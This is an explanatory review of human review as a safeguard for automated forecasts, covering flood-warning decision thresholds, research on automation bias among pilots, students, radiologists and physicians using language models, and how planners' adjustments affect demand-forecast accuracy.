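# Do people use the extra information? Human review as a safeguard for automated forecasts

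## What is this safeguard, and what must happen for it to work?

Many organisations use human review as a safeguard when they base decisions on automated forecasts. An automated forecast is a prediction that a statistical or AI model makes without a person's judgment, such as next month's demand for a product, the probability of a flood or a defendant's risk of rearrest. A human reviewer can accept, change or reject the system's output before it takes effect. Engineers and lawyers call this arrangement a human in the loop. Besides an instruction, the reviewer often sees extra information, such as probabilities, likely damage, reasons for the output, or who would suffer from a mistake.

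The hope is that a person with this information will catch cases where the model is wrong, and cases where the model is right but the action based on it is bad. That depends on whether people use the information, which means deciding differently because of it, in the direction it supports. A reviewer who is glad to see a probability but makes the same decision they would have made without it has not used it.

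### From a forecast to a decision

A forecast alone does not settle what to do. A 20% chance of flooding may justify moving patients out of a riverside hospital but not closing a footpath. Weather services therefore issue a warning when the model's probability reaches a threshold, which depends on how bad people think a missed flood is compared with a false alarm. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) illustrates this with an invented river town. Above three metres, the river floods a causeway and drivers have to take a detour. The townspeople think a miss and a false alarm are about equally bad, so the service should warn once the probability reaches 50%. Above six metres, the water cuts off a third of the town. A miss is then four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold falls to 20%. In general, the threshold is c_f/(c_f + c_m), where c_f measures how bad a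 false alarm is and c_m how bad a miss is.

Meteorologists have long used a closely related formula, the cost-loss rule: act whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model, applies the rule across a range of ratios because users' ratios may differ greatly. This variation is probably the best reason to show people a probability. A recommended action assumes one ratio, so it can be wrong for a user with a different ratio even when the forecast is excellent.

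The reviewer usually gets involved after someone has made that choice. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) divides a decision system into three roles: a moderator, which turns a situation into a question; a generator, which analyses data and builds options; and a decider, which picks one. A person, a machine or both can fill each role. A reviewer typically shares the decider's role and has little say in the other two. The paper also describes how responsibility can be lost between the analyst, who writes general rules in advance, and the decision-maker, who knows the local exceptions, because each may assume the other is dealing with a problem. At a flood desk, the modeller may expect the duty officer to adjust for the town, while the officer assumes the threshold already does.

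### One flood warning, shown three ways

Suppose a town has a levee six metres high, and the model forecasts a 20% chance that the river will rise above it tomorrow. A flood would cost 8 million. Evacuating people and their belongings costs 1 million and prevents that loss. The system advises evacuation only when the probability reaches 50%.

| Display | What the duty officer sees |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Expected peak tomorrow: 5.4 metres. Levee: 6 metres. |
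| Recommendation | No evacuation. |
| Fuller display | No evacuation, because the flood probability is below 50%. Flood probability: 20%. Loss in a flood: 8 million. Cost of evacuation: 1 million. |

The fuller display adds uncertainty information (the 20%), impact information (the 8 million) and a reason (the threshold). It could also leave out the recommendation, and its smallest version would show only a probability. Only an officer with the fuller display can see that the advice does not fit the town. A false alarm wastes 1 million. A miss costs 8 million, which is 7 million more than evacuating, so the formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5%, for this town. The probability is 20%, so the town should evacuate.

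How much a more detailed forecast display can help depends on what the simpler one leaves out. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone deciding whether to salt a car park. The expected overnight low is always 5°C, but the spread around it varies, so the chance of frost ranges from under 1% to about 16%. The person loses 100 points for not salting when there is frost and 10 for salting when there isn't. A perfectly rational person who sees only the expected low never salts, and loses an average of 7.96 points a night. If they also see the spread, the average loss drops to 5.69. The difference of 2.27 points is the value of the information, and the most a real person can gain from the display.

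The same example shows how an experiment in this field can give participants very little reason to look at the display. If the researcher paid a dollar per decision and deducted a cent for each point lost, a participant who read the display perfectly would earn 94.3 cents, and one who ignored it would earn 92 cents.

### Who recommends it

Much of the advice to show more information comes from forecasters. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, interviewed 21 experts about the harm forecasts can do. Sixteen were practitioners in fields including retail, supply chains, software, public health and humanitarian work, and five were academics. The study defines forecasting as predicting future values from a series of past ones, so it covers demand, epidemics and disasters but includes no interviewees from the courts.

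From the interviews Rostami-Tabar and colleagues drew ten strategies for reducing harm. Four concern what the user of a forecast gets to see:

- fit the forecast to the decision it serves
- publish a "model card" with the data, the assumptions and the name of someone accountable
- communicate uncertainty
- prefer simple models that people can interpret

The other six are about how forecasters work. Forecasters should ask users for feedback, follow best practice in training and evaluating models, audit for bias, consider how a published forecast might cause harm, control who receives it and how they use it, and concentrate on high-risk areas. The interviewees stressed the need to communicate uncertainty. One said that "providing just one number is never good enough in decision-making systems", and another that people who are told nothing about uncertainty make their own assumptions, some of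 them harmful.

In weather warning, the advice has official backing. The 2015 guidelines of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) start from the premise that a good forecast of the weather is no longer enough, because people also need to know what the weather might do and how to stay safe. The WMO reasoned that harm continued despite accurate and timely warnings because neither emergency authorities nor the public understood the likely impacts. Organisations also have a legal motive for human review, since regulators usually scrutinise fully automated systems more closely than those with a person in the loop.

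The interviews also give reasons for doubt. A customer manager at a software vendor said that people "tend to only look at the deterministic forecast", meaning the single number, and discard the bounds around it. Many interviewees reported that managers do not understand the difference between a point estimate and a distribution, and become confused or angry when a forecast "turns out wrong". Another interviewee said that some public health staff saw the wide spread of an early-season flu forecast as an admission of not knowing what was going on, although the spread was right for the data available at the time.

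Many also thought that adjusting a forecast usually does more harm than good. Managers react to random variation because they mistake it for a signal. Their corrections also take time to show results. For example, a marketing team may spend months planning how to counter a forecast of low demand, and the plan then takes more time to affect sales. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest recording every correction and comparing it with the original forecast once the actual figures are in.

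All this is expert opinion, mostly from people who make or sell forecasts, and it doesn't show how often users ignore the bounds or managers make things worse. Human review can only help when the reviewer changes what the system would have done, but the same experts who want to give reviewers more information have a low opinion of the changes reviewers make.

### The steps that must all succeed

For the extra information to do any good at the flood desk, five things have to happen:

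1. The officer notices the 20% and the 8 million.
2. The officer understands them, and does not read 20% as "it will not flood".
3. The officer's belief about tomorrow's danger changes.
4. The decision changes with the belief.
5. The new decision is better than the old one by an ethical standard that someone has stated.

The first four closely follow research on warnings. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) reviews how people respond to disasters and concludes that they must receive a warning, pay attention to it and comprehend it before they can judge the threat or act. In Saragosa, Texas, for example, people who listened to Spanish-language radio missed tornado warnings broadcast on an English-language station. Many people who do hear a warning don't understand words like "hypocenter" and "millirem". *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach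 to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) sets out a similar sequence for safety warnings at work, with motivation as a separate stage between belief and behaviour, and notes that processing can stop at any stage. Forecasting agencies think of their own work in the same way. *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain* (Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues, 2023) says that even the best possible hazard forecast is "essentially useless" if one link between forecaster and decision-maker fails.

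Lindell and Perry observe that an extremely credible or powerful source may get people to evacuate at once with no explanation. A bare recommendation is fast for the same reason, since the reviewer needs little besides trust to act on it. But a reviewer who trusts the system that much will also follow it when it is wrong, and may fall into automation bias, the habit of giving an automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Lindell and Perry also found that poor responses to disasters more often come from inadequate information than from faulty thinking, which favours the fuller display. Their evidence is mainly about the public, though, and a professional at a flood desk may behave differently.

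To show where people fail when using a display, Wu and colleagues separate two kinds of loss. Belief loss arises when people respond in the same way to displays that carry different information, like an officer who treats 5% and 20% alike. Optimisation loss arises when people's responses vary with the information but they still don't make the best choices available. With a yes-or-no choice, the two are hard to separate unless the researcher also asks people what they believe. Wu and colleagues point out that many studies of uncertainty displays instead measure satisfaction or confidence, which may have no clear relation, or even an inverse one, to rational use of the information.

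### What the steps do to the savings

If the town does nothing, its expected loss is 20% of 8 million, or 1.6 million. Evacuating costs 1 million. Following the recommendation saves nothing, but an officer who makes full use of the probability and the loss figure will evacuate, which saves an expected 0.6 million.

Now suppose that 40% of officers read the panel and half of those act on it. One officer in five then evacuates, and the average saving is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 million, or 0.12 million. Four fifths of the benefit is lost, even though the forecast was sound and every number needed was on the screen. The saving would double to 0.24 million if all the readers acted, or if twice as many officers read the panel. A better forecast would not help the 60% who never read it.

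The percentages are invented, but losses on this scale are plausible. Perrels, Nurmi and Nurmi (2012), in *Weather service chain analysis*, multiplied the fractions of value that survive each step from forecast to benefit for road users in Finland. They estimated that drivers realised only 14% of the potential value of weather information, about 36 million euros a year, and that better forecast accuracy alone would add at most 3 million. The figures are preliminary and come from conference slides. Perrels and colleagues also noted that highly professional users, such as airlines, shipping and power companies, come quite near the full potential. We would need to measure where a given reviewer falls between a motorist and an airline dispatcher.

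The multiplication is also valid only if whoever acts on the panel is right to act. On a night when the flood probability is 5%, the expected loss is 0.4 million and an evacuation loses a net 0.6 million. An officer who evacuates on both kinds of night because the words "8 million" are frightening gains 0.6 million on one and loses 0.6 million on the other. So a study in which a fuller display only makes people more cautious has not shown that they use the information. It needs cases in which the information supports not acting.

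### Better by which standard?

If a 20% forecast is well calibrated, the river floods on twenty of every hundred nights with that forecast. An officer who never evacuates makes the right call on eighty of those nights, and the town loses 160 million. An officer who always evacuates is right on only twenty, but this costs the town 100 million. The first officer does far better by share of correct calls, which is also the standard behind the system's 50% threshold, since that threshold treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The second officer does better by cost, even though the forecast is equally accurate in both cases.

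If the 8 million falls on tenants without insurance, while the town pays the 1 million from its budget, the cost calculation stays the same because it treats every unit of money alike, whoever loses it. Kind, Botzen and Aerts (2020) criticize ordinary flood planning for this in *Social vulnerability in cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management*. They consider a 1-in-500 yearly chance of losing 500 dollars, which is an expected loss of 1 dollar a year. By their formula, a person who earns 10,000 dollars a year would pay about 1 dollar to remove the risk, and a person who earns 700 would pay about 3. Insurance narrows this gap by spreading the damage over many people. In their case study, the usual method undervalued flood protection by up to a factor of 30.

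If the tenants' loss counts three times over, to borrow that ratio for illustration, the 8 million weighs as much as 24 million and evacuation is right above a probability of about 4%. The three standards then give different advice:

| Standard | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct calls | Stay | Stay |
| Expected cost | Evacuate | Stay |
| Loss weighted for poverty | Evacuate | Evacuate |

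The conflict also arises in real budgets. *Alternative Risk Metrics to Evaluate Tradeoffs between Efficiency and Equity* (Johnson and Geldner, 2023) compared ways to spend 3.64 billion dollars on raising or buying out flood-prone homes in Louisiana. One ranking used dollars of damage avoided, which favours expensive houses, and the other treated every home as if it had the same value. Only about half of the homes were selected under every weighting of the two. However, starting from the pure dollar ranking, giving up only one percentage point of damage reduction added about 4.2 points on the equal-value measure.

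Reviewers also need a definition of "fair". Johnson and Geldner call it egalitarian to give each household equal consideration and prioritarian to put the poor first, and a reviewer could hold either view. The right threshold also depends on who pays for the precaution. If the tenants lose wages and pay for their own transport when they evacuate, the 1 million deserves the same triple weight as the 8 million, and the threshold goes back to 12.5%. An officer whose panel listed the tenants' flood losses but not their evacuation costs would evacuate them too readily, believing this was the fairer decision.

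## Why do people accept a recommendation that other evidence contradicts?

A duty officer with the fuller flood display has enough evidence to reject the system's advice not to evacuate. In experiments, many pilots, doctors and students who also had enough evidence to reject a system's advice still followed it.

People who rely on such systems make two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice when other available evidence contradicts it, such as evacuating a town on a false alert while the river gauge reads low. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as ignoring a rising gauge because no alert came. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define automation bias by these two errors in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in computerised cockpits. They attribute both to people relying on the computer as a shortcut and no longer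 looking for other information.

### Experiments in flight simulators

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and a checklist for dealing with it. When an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, 75% of pilots did so, although other instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

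Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another simulation, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false message of an engine fire. Beforehand, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire that they could check. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

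To find out how much of this was due to automation, the psychologist Linda Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a basic flight simulator. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever their plane passed certain points on a map, and watch four gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions.

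Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained more on the events where the aid was right than they lost on the others. All were undergraduates earning course credit, with no passengers at risk, so the error rates probably don't apply to airline crews. The comparison between the groups is still good evidence that the aid made students less watchful.

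### Four possible causes

Researchers have proposed several causes, and they lead to different predictions about what happens when a designer adds information to the screen.

People may accept a contradicted recommendation because checking it takes effort, and they tend to spend as little mental effort as they can. If so, extra information will help only when it makes checking easier, and an officer will skip figures that require mental arithmetic. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. On simple cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with prescribing without advice, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with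 19,774 participants and concluded that people accept more wrong advice when it is hard to verify.

People may overlook contradictory evidence because their attention is divided, even when they are trying hard. Someone who is steering, following a map and reading gauges may leave whatever the automation covers to the automation. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias and complacency, the failure to monitor a system closely, to shared mechanisms of attention and decision-making. If attention is the problem, more information could make things worse, because each new figure competes with the rest, and where and when it appears would matter more than its content. But the review also gives some support for a fuller display, because bias tended to be greater when users had no indication of how confident to be in each case. Bias also tended to be greater when an aid recommended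 a specific action than when it only supported the user's analysis. Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, though, since people also follow wrong advice when they have a single task, such as reading a heart trace.

Parasuraman and Manzey also blamed excessive trust. A person who trusts the computer more than it deserves may read and understand the contrary evidence but still give it too little weight. More of the same evidence would then help little, and the reviewer would need information about how reliable the system is.

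Skitka tested this by giving people the conflicting evidence directly, so they didn't have to look for it. She asked 70 students to imagine being pilots who heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. She then told them how reliable each source was, for example 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges, and asked which engine they would turn off. Over 18 such choices, students mostly followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01. In a similar scenario about an overheating car, it was −0.01. Skitka concluded that the people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

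This result supports the fuller display, since the students used contrary evidence when it was as prominent as the recommendation and came with a stated reliability. However, they had no other task, and Skitka had made sure they understood both readings before they chose.

Later experiments show that some people discount evidence they have already taken in. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had participants study another player's record in a financial trust game and judge whether that player would cooperate. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, among participants who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated anyway without advice, but 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Jovchevski and colleagues call this "strong" automation bias because the person has attended to the contrary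 evidence, and use "weak" for cases where the person never checks.

People may rely on a recommendation more than their stated trust in it suggests. Skitka's students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Romeo and Conti also describe radiologists who rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI but relied on it anyway. Staff who say in a survey that they are sceptical could therefore still be prone to automation bias.

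Finally, people may put in less effort when they share a task with a computer, as they often do in groups. An officer might assume that the system has already taken the 8 million into account. If this explanation is right, extra information makes no difference until someone is clearly responsible for acting on it. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. But they reported this feeling after the task, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done.

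Attempts to restore responsibility have had mixed results. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error. In other work, her group found that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. But Romeo and Conti report that when Kupfer and colleagues (2023) emphasised responsibility to people selecting job candidates, it did not significantly affect how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations.

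People's failure to check other evidence seems to best explain the simulator errors, including many of the commission errors. Too much trust in the recommendation better explains why people abandon a judgment they have already formed. A fuller display should help more with failure to check than with excess trust, if the contrary evidence is easy to see and quick to use.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

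Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

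| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm, though, because it is measured against reading with correct advice rather than reading unaided, so part of it is the loss of good help. The run of ten correct suggestions may also have encouraged reliance. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

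Doctors have since begun to consult language models such as ChatGPT, which give advice in fluent prose instead of a category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested whether wrong advice would still mislead them if they could choose when to use the model. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% in each group consulted the model, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

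In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the damage by adding information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how they gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red-amber-green style light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

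That trial tested a fuller display directly, and the display worked. However, the interval is wide, and the physicians received the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it is unclear which helped. People who have stopped checking the advice may also start following the lights instead, in which case a green light on wrong advice would be worse than no light.

### Does expertise, training or a warning protect people?

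Expertise usually helps people reject a wrong recommendation, but not enough to rely on. When Bond and colleagues (2018) gave 30 physicians incorrect automated diagnoses of heart traces, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians. Romeo and Conti conclude from this and similar studies that professional experience is the most important protection. But experience may not protect equally against both kinds of error. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists more often accepted a category that was too high, but all groups were about equally likely to miss something when the suggested category was too low. Mosier and colleagues even found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

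Knowledge of AI is a less dependable protection. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with AI advice. According to Romeo and Conti, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew a great deal relied on it about as much as they should. A short course may therefore not protect reviewers. The physicians in the 2025 trial scored lower with flawed advice despite their 20 hours of training.

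Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes, so that they turn to training or new procedures that address only some of them. Skitka's second experiment supports this. She told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84 and the second 3.31. The third group still followed 2.59, although its lesson was the only one of the three approaches to make a significant difference. None of the training reduced omission errors.

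Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every instruction that half of the students received, and it had no effect. Because it appeared on both right and wrong instructions, it didn't help students decide which ones to check. The lights in the 2026 trial differed from case to case, which may be why they did better. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, however, a general warning that the AI might make errors led people to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

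### Why agreement is not the same as bias

A good reviewer of an accurate system would agree with it most of the time, so approving nearly everything it recommends doesn't show that a reviewer has stopped thinking. Skitka's figures help us tell these two kinds of reviewer apart. The table shows results for the average student with the aid, over 100 events. Where the aid failed to announce an event, going along with it means doing nothing.

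| | Went along with the aid | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 83.0 | 5.0 | 88 |
| Aid wrong, or silent when it should have alerted | 6.4 | 5.6 | 12 |
| Total | 89.4 | 10.6 | 100 |

The students agreed with the aid about 89% of the time, and a perfect student would have agreed 88% of the time, so the overall rate shows almost no problem. The problem appears only in the cases where the aid was wrong. Students agreed with it in 53% of those cases, when a perfect student would have agreed in none.

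The students needed some evidence about which recommendations to reject. Telling them to disagree more often would not have solved the problem. If they had reversed one in ten of their agreements at random, they would have spoiled about eight correct responses and fixed only 0.6 wrong ones on average.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. Rejecting good advice can also lead to worse decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

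People can also agree with a system for reasons other than automation bias. They may have reached the same conclusion themselves. Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review, including one of 124 police officers, found no automation bias. Participants accepted recommendations that fitted what they already believed and were sceptical of the others. People may also follow a system to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues describe doctors who follow NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, because prescribing against its recommendations could get them flagged as overprescribers. Better information on the screen would not help a doctor in that position.

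Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the physicians would have caught wrong advice, since they may have paid the chatbot little attention.

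### When is it wrong to defer?

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, especially if it reliably outperforms people on a task that they cannot check in a reasonable time. They object to deferring despite having seen evidence that the system is wrong. In their hypothetical example, a system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has a significant history of smoking, and concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient anyway.

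One of their objections is that this radiologist is no longer acting autonomously, because the action contradicts their own belief. They concede that this holds only if the radiologist is confident, since someone who is unsure and believes the system is the better judge can defer without contradiction. Even then, they argue, a person who repeatedly gives up correct judgments for wrong ones and never trusts the system any less has stopped responding to evidence. They partly blame organisations. Staff who must justify every departure from the system, but never their agreement with it, may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

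Their other objection is about duty. A person is put in charge of a high-stakes decision because someone should answer for it with reasons specific to the case. In their view, "the system is usually right" is not a good enough reason when the reviewer has seen evidence that it is wrong this time. They consider a mistake made this way more troubling than the same mistake by a fully autonomous system, because the person was there to prevent it.

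One objection is that a system's track record is itself evidence about the case at hand. If a system is right far more often than the doctor when they disagree, a patient might well prefer a doctor who defers. Jovchevski and colleagues respond with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The system rates the applicant as high-risk, but the officer knows that its data contain too few people with that kind of income. The officer defers anyway because the system has generally been accurate. This is a convincing case of bias because the officer already had a specific reason to think that the general record did not apply.

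Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing when they use wrong outcomes to judge whether someone trusted a system too much. A doctor who sensibly follows a system that is right 95% of the time will still be wrong in one case in twenty. They cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own figure with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, but the experts could not have known at the time which estimates would get worse, and a difference of nine could easily be chance.

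The flood officer is in a similar position to the loan officer. An excellent record of predicting floods is no evidence that the system's 50% threshold suits the town, so the officer can trust the forecast completely and still have good reason to reject the recommendation.

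## When people override an automated forecast, do they improve it?

Reviewers can also do harm by changing a correct output. Some of the best evidence on how often this happens comes from demand forecasting, because planners change thousands of computer forecasts and their companies later see the actual sales, so a planner's changes are much easier to check than a court's decision to depart from a risk score.

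*Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopaedic review of the field, describes adjusting a statistical forecast as the most common form of judgmental forecasting in business. Planners make these adjustments to add their experience and information the model lacks, such as a sales promotion planned for next month.

### How adjustments affect accuracy

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006, an early version of a paper they published in 2009) compared about 66,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. One company made pharmaceuticals, one made food, one made household cleaning products, and one was a retailer. At each company, software forecast sales of every product from its past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to agree on changes.

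The food manufacturer changed 92% of its forecasts, the pharmaceutical company 63% and the maker of cleaning products 61%. The retailer changed only 8% to 14%, depending on the product group. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the retailer had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. They probably didn't have time to change more of them.

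The table shows how far the forecasts were from actual sales, as a percentage of those sales. A forecast of 120 units when the company sells 100 has an error of 20%.

| | Average error: software | Average error: after change | Median error: software | Median error: after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward changes | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward changes | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
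| Retailer, upward changes | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward changes | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward changes improved accuracy at both kinds of company. The manufacturers' upward changes lowered the median error but raised the average, probably because a minority of very bad changes outweighed many small improvements. Together, the manufacturers' upward and downward changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Making only the downward changes would have reduced it by about 9.3 points over the same set of forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin put the gain from banning upward changes at over 20 points, but that figure covers only the forecasts that were lowered.

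The measure exaggerates the difference between upward and downward changes. A forecast can be too low by at most 100% of sales, but it can be too high by any amount, so a bad upward change can raise the average error much more. The manufacturers' planners moved the forecast in the wrong direction in 34% of their upward changes and 28% of their downward ones, a smaller gap than the average errors suggest. They were still too optimistic. The forecast was above actual sales 66% of the time after an upward change, compared with 46% after a downward change.

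Large changes were more often justified than small ones. When Fildes and colleagues split the manufacturers' changes at the median size, 74% of the larger upward changes were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones, which is barely better than chance. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. However, planners' forecasts became more biased as the changes got larger. Planners often had a good reason to change the forecast but overestimated how much difference it would make.

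The retailer's very poor results are partly misleading because its forecasters were often trying to estimate how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. That amount is closer to the top of a prediction interval than to the most likely sales. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. This can be sensible, but they called the result a "forecast", so other managers could easily mistake it for expected sales. The forecasters had also never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable.

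These companies used simple software. At the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure would have been more accurate on average than the software's forecast, so planners had some reason to distrust it. Better models leave less room for improvement. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, used a dataset of 30 million forecasts from 2019 to study planners' changes to AI forecasts at a large European retailer. On average, the changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. Large upward changes were often inaccurate, and they outnumbered large downward changes, which were generally more accurate.

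### Why planners change so many forecasts

People sometimes change a forecast in response to random variation. Fildes and Goodwin observed that people in review meetings had an explanation for every movement in a sales graph. They said that customers had stocked up because they expected a price rise, and had not stocked up before an earlier one because interest rates were high. A statistical forecast that treats most movements as noise looks dull next to such stories. Fildes and Goodwin compare these explanations to Bloomberg's coverage of US Treasury prices on the day in 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture. Prices rose and then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg used the capture to explain both movements.

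An on-screen message telling people that their changes do harm may not stop them. Fildes and colleagues describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making unnecessary changes even though a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

Optimism explains why upward changes do worse. Planners pick up some of the enthusiasm that sales and marketing staff have for their own promotions. When the manufacturers' planners changed a forecast in the period after a change in the wrong direction, they got the direction wrong again 33% of the time, and 43% of the time if the new change was upward. Such repeated mistakes should be rare under another explanation Fildes and colleagues considered, that planners foresee a real rise in demand but expect it too early.

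Planners also want to show that they are doing their job, and Fildes and Goodwin saw many tiny changes that seemed to serve as a "calling card". A consultant told them that people change more of the forecasts that come up early in a meeting, because later on they are tired and feel that they have done enough to justify the meeting. A doctor clicking through one medication alert after another may tire in a similar way and give the later alerts less attention.

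Planners sometimes know something important. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews several studies in which they did. Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that managers at a British healthcare company were good at picking out inaccurate statistical forecasts, and that the managers' changes improved accuracy overall but made the forecasts too optimistic. Sanders and Ritzman (1992) found that experienced warehouse planners roughly matched a statistical method on products with steady demand and beat it on products with highly variable demand.

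Recording the reason for each change would help a company distinguish real knowledge from explanations invented for random variation. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to keep such a record, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

### Do people distrust algorithms?

Planners may also change forecasts out of a general dislike of being told what to do by a computer. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People were especially likely to avoid the algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

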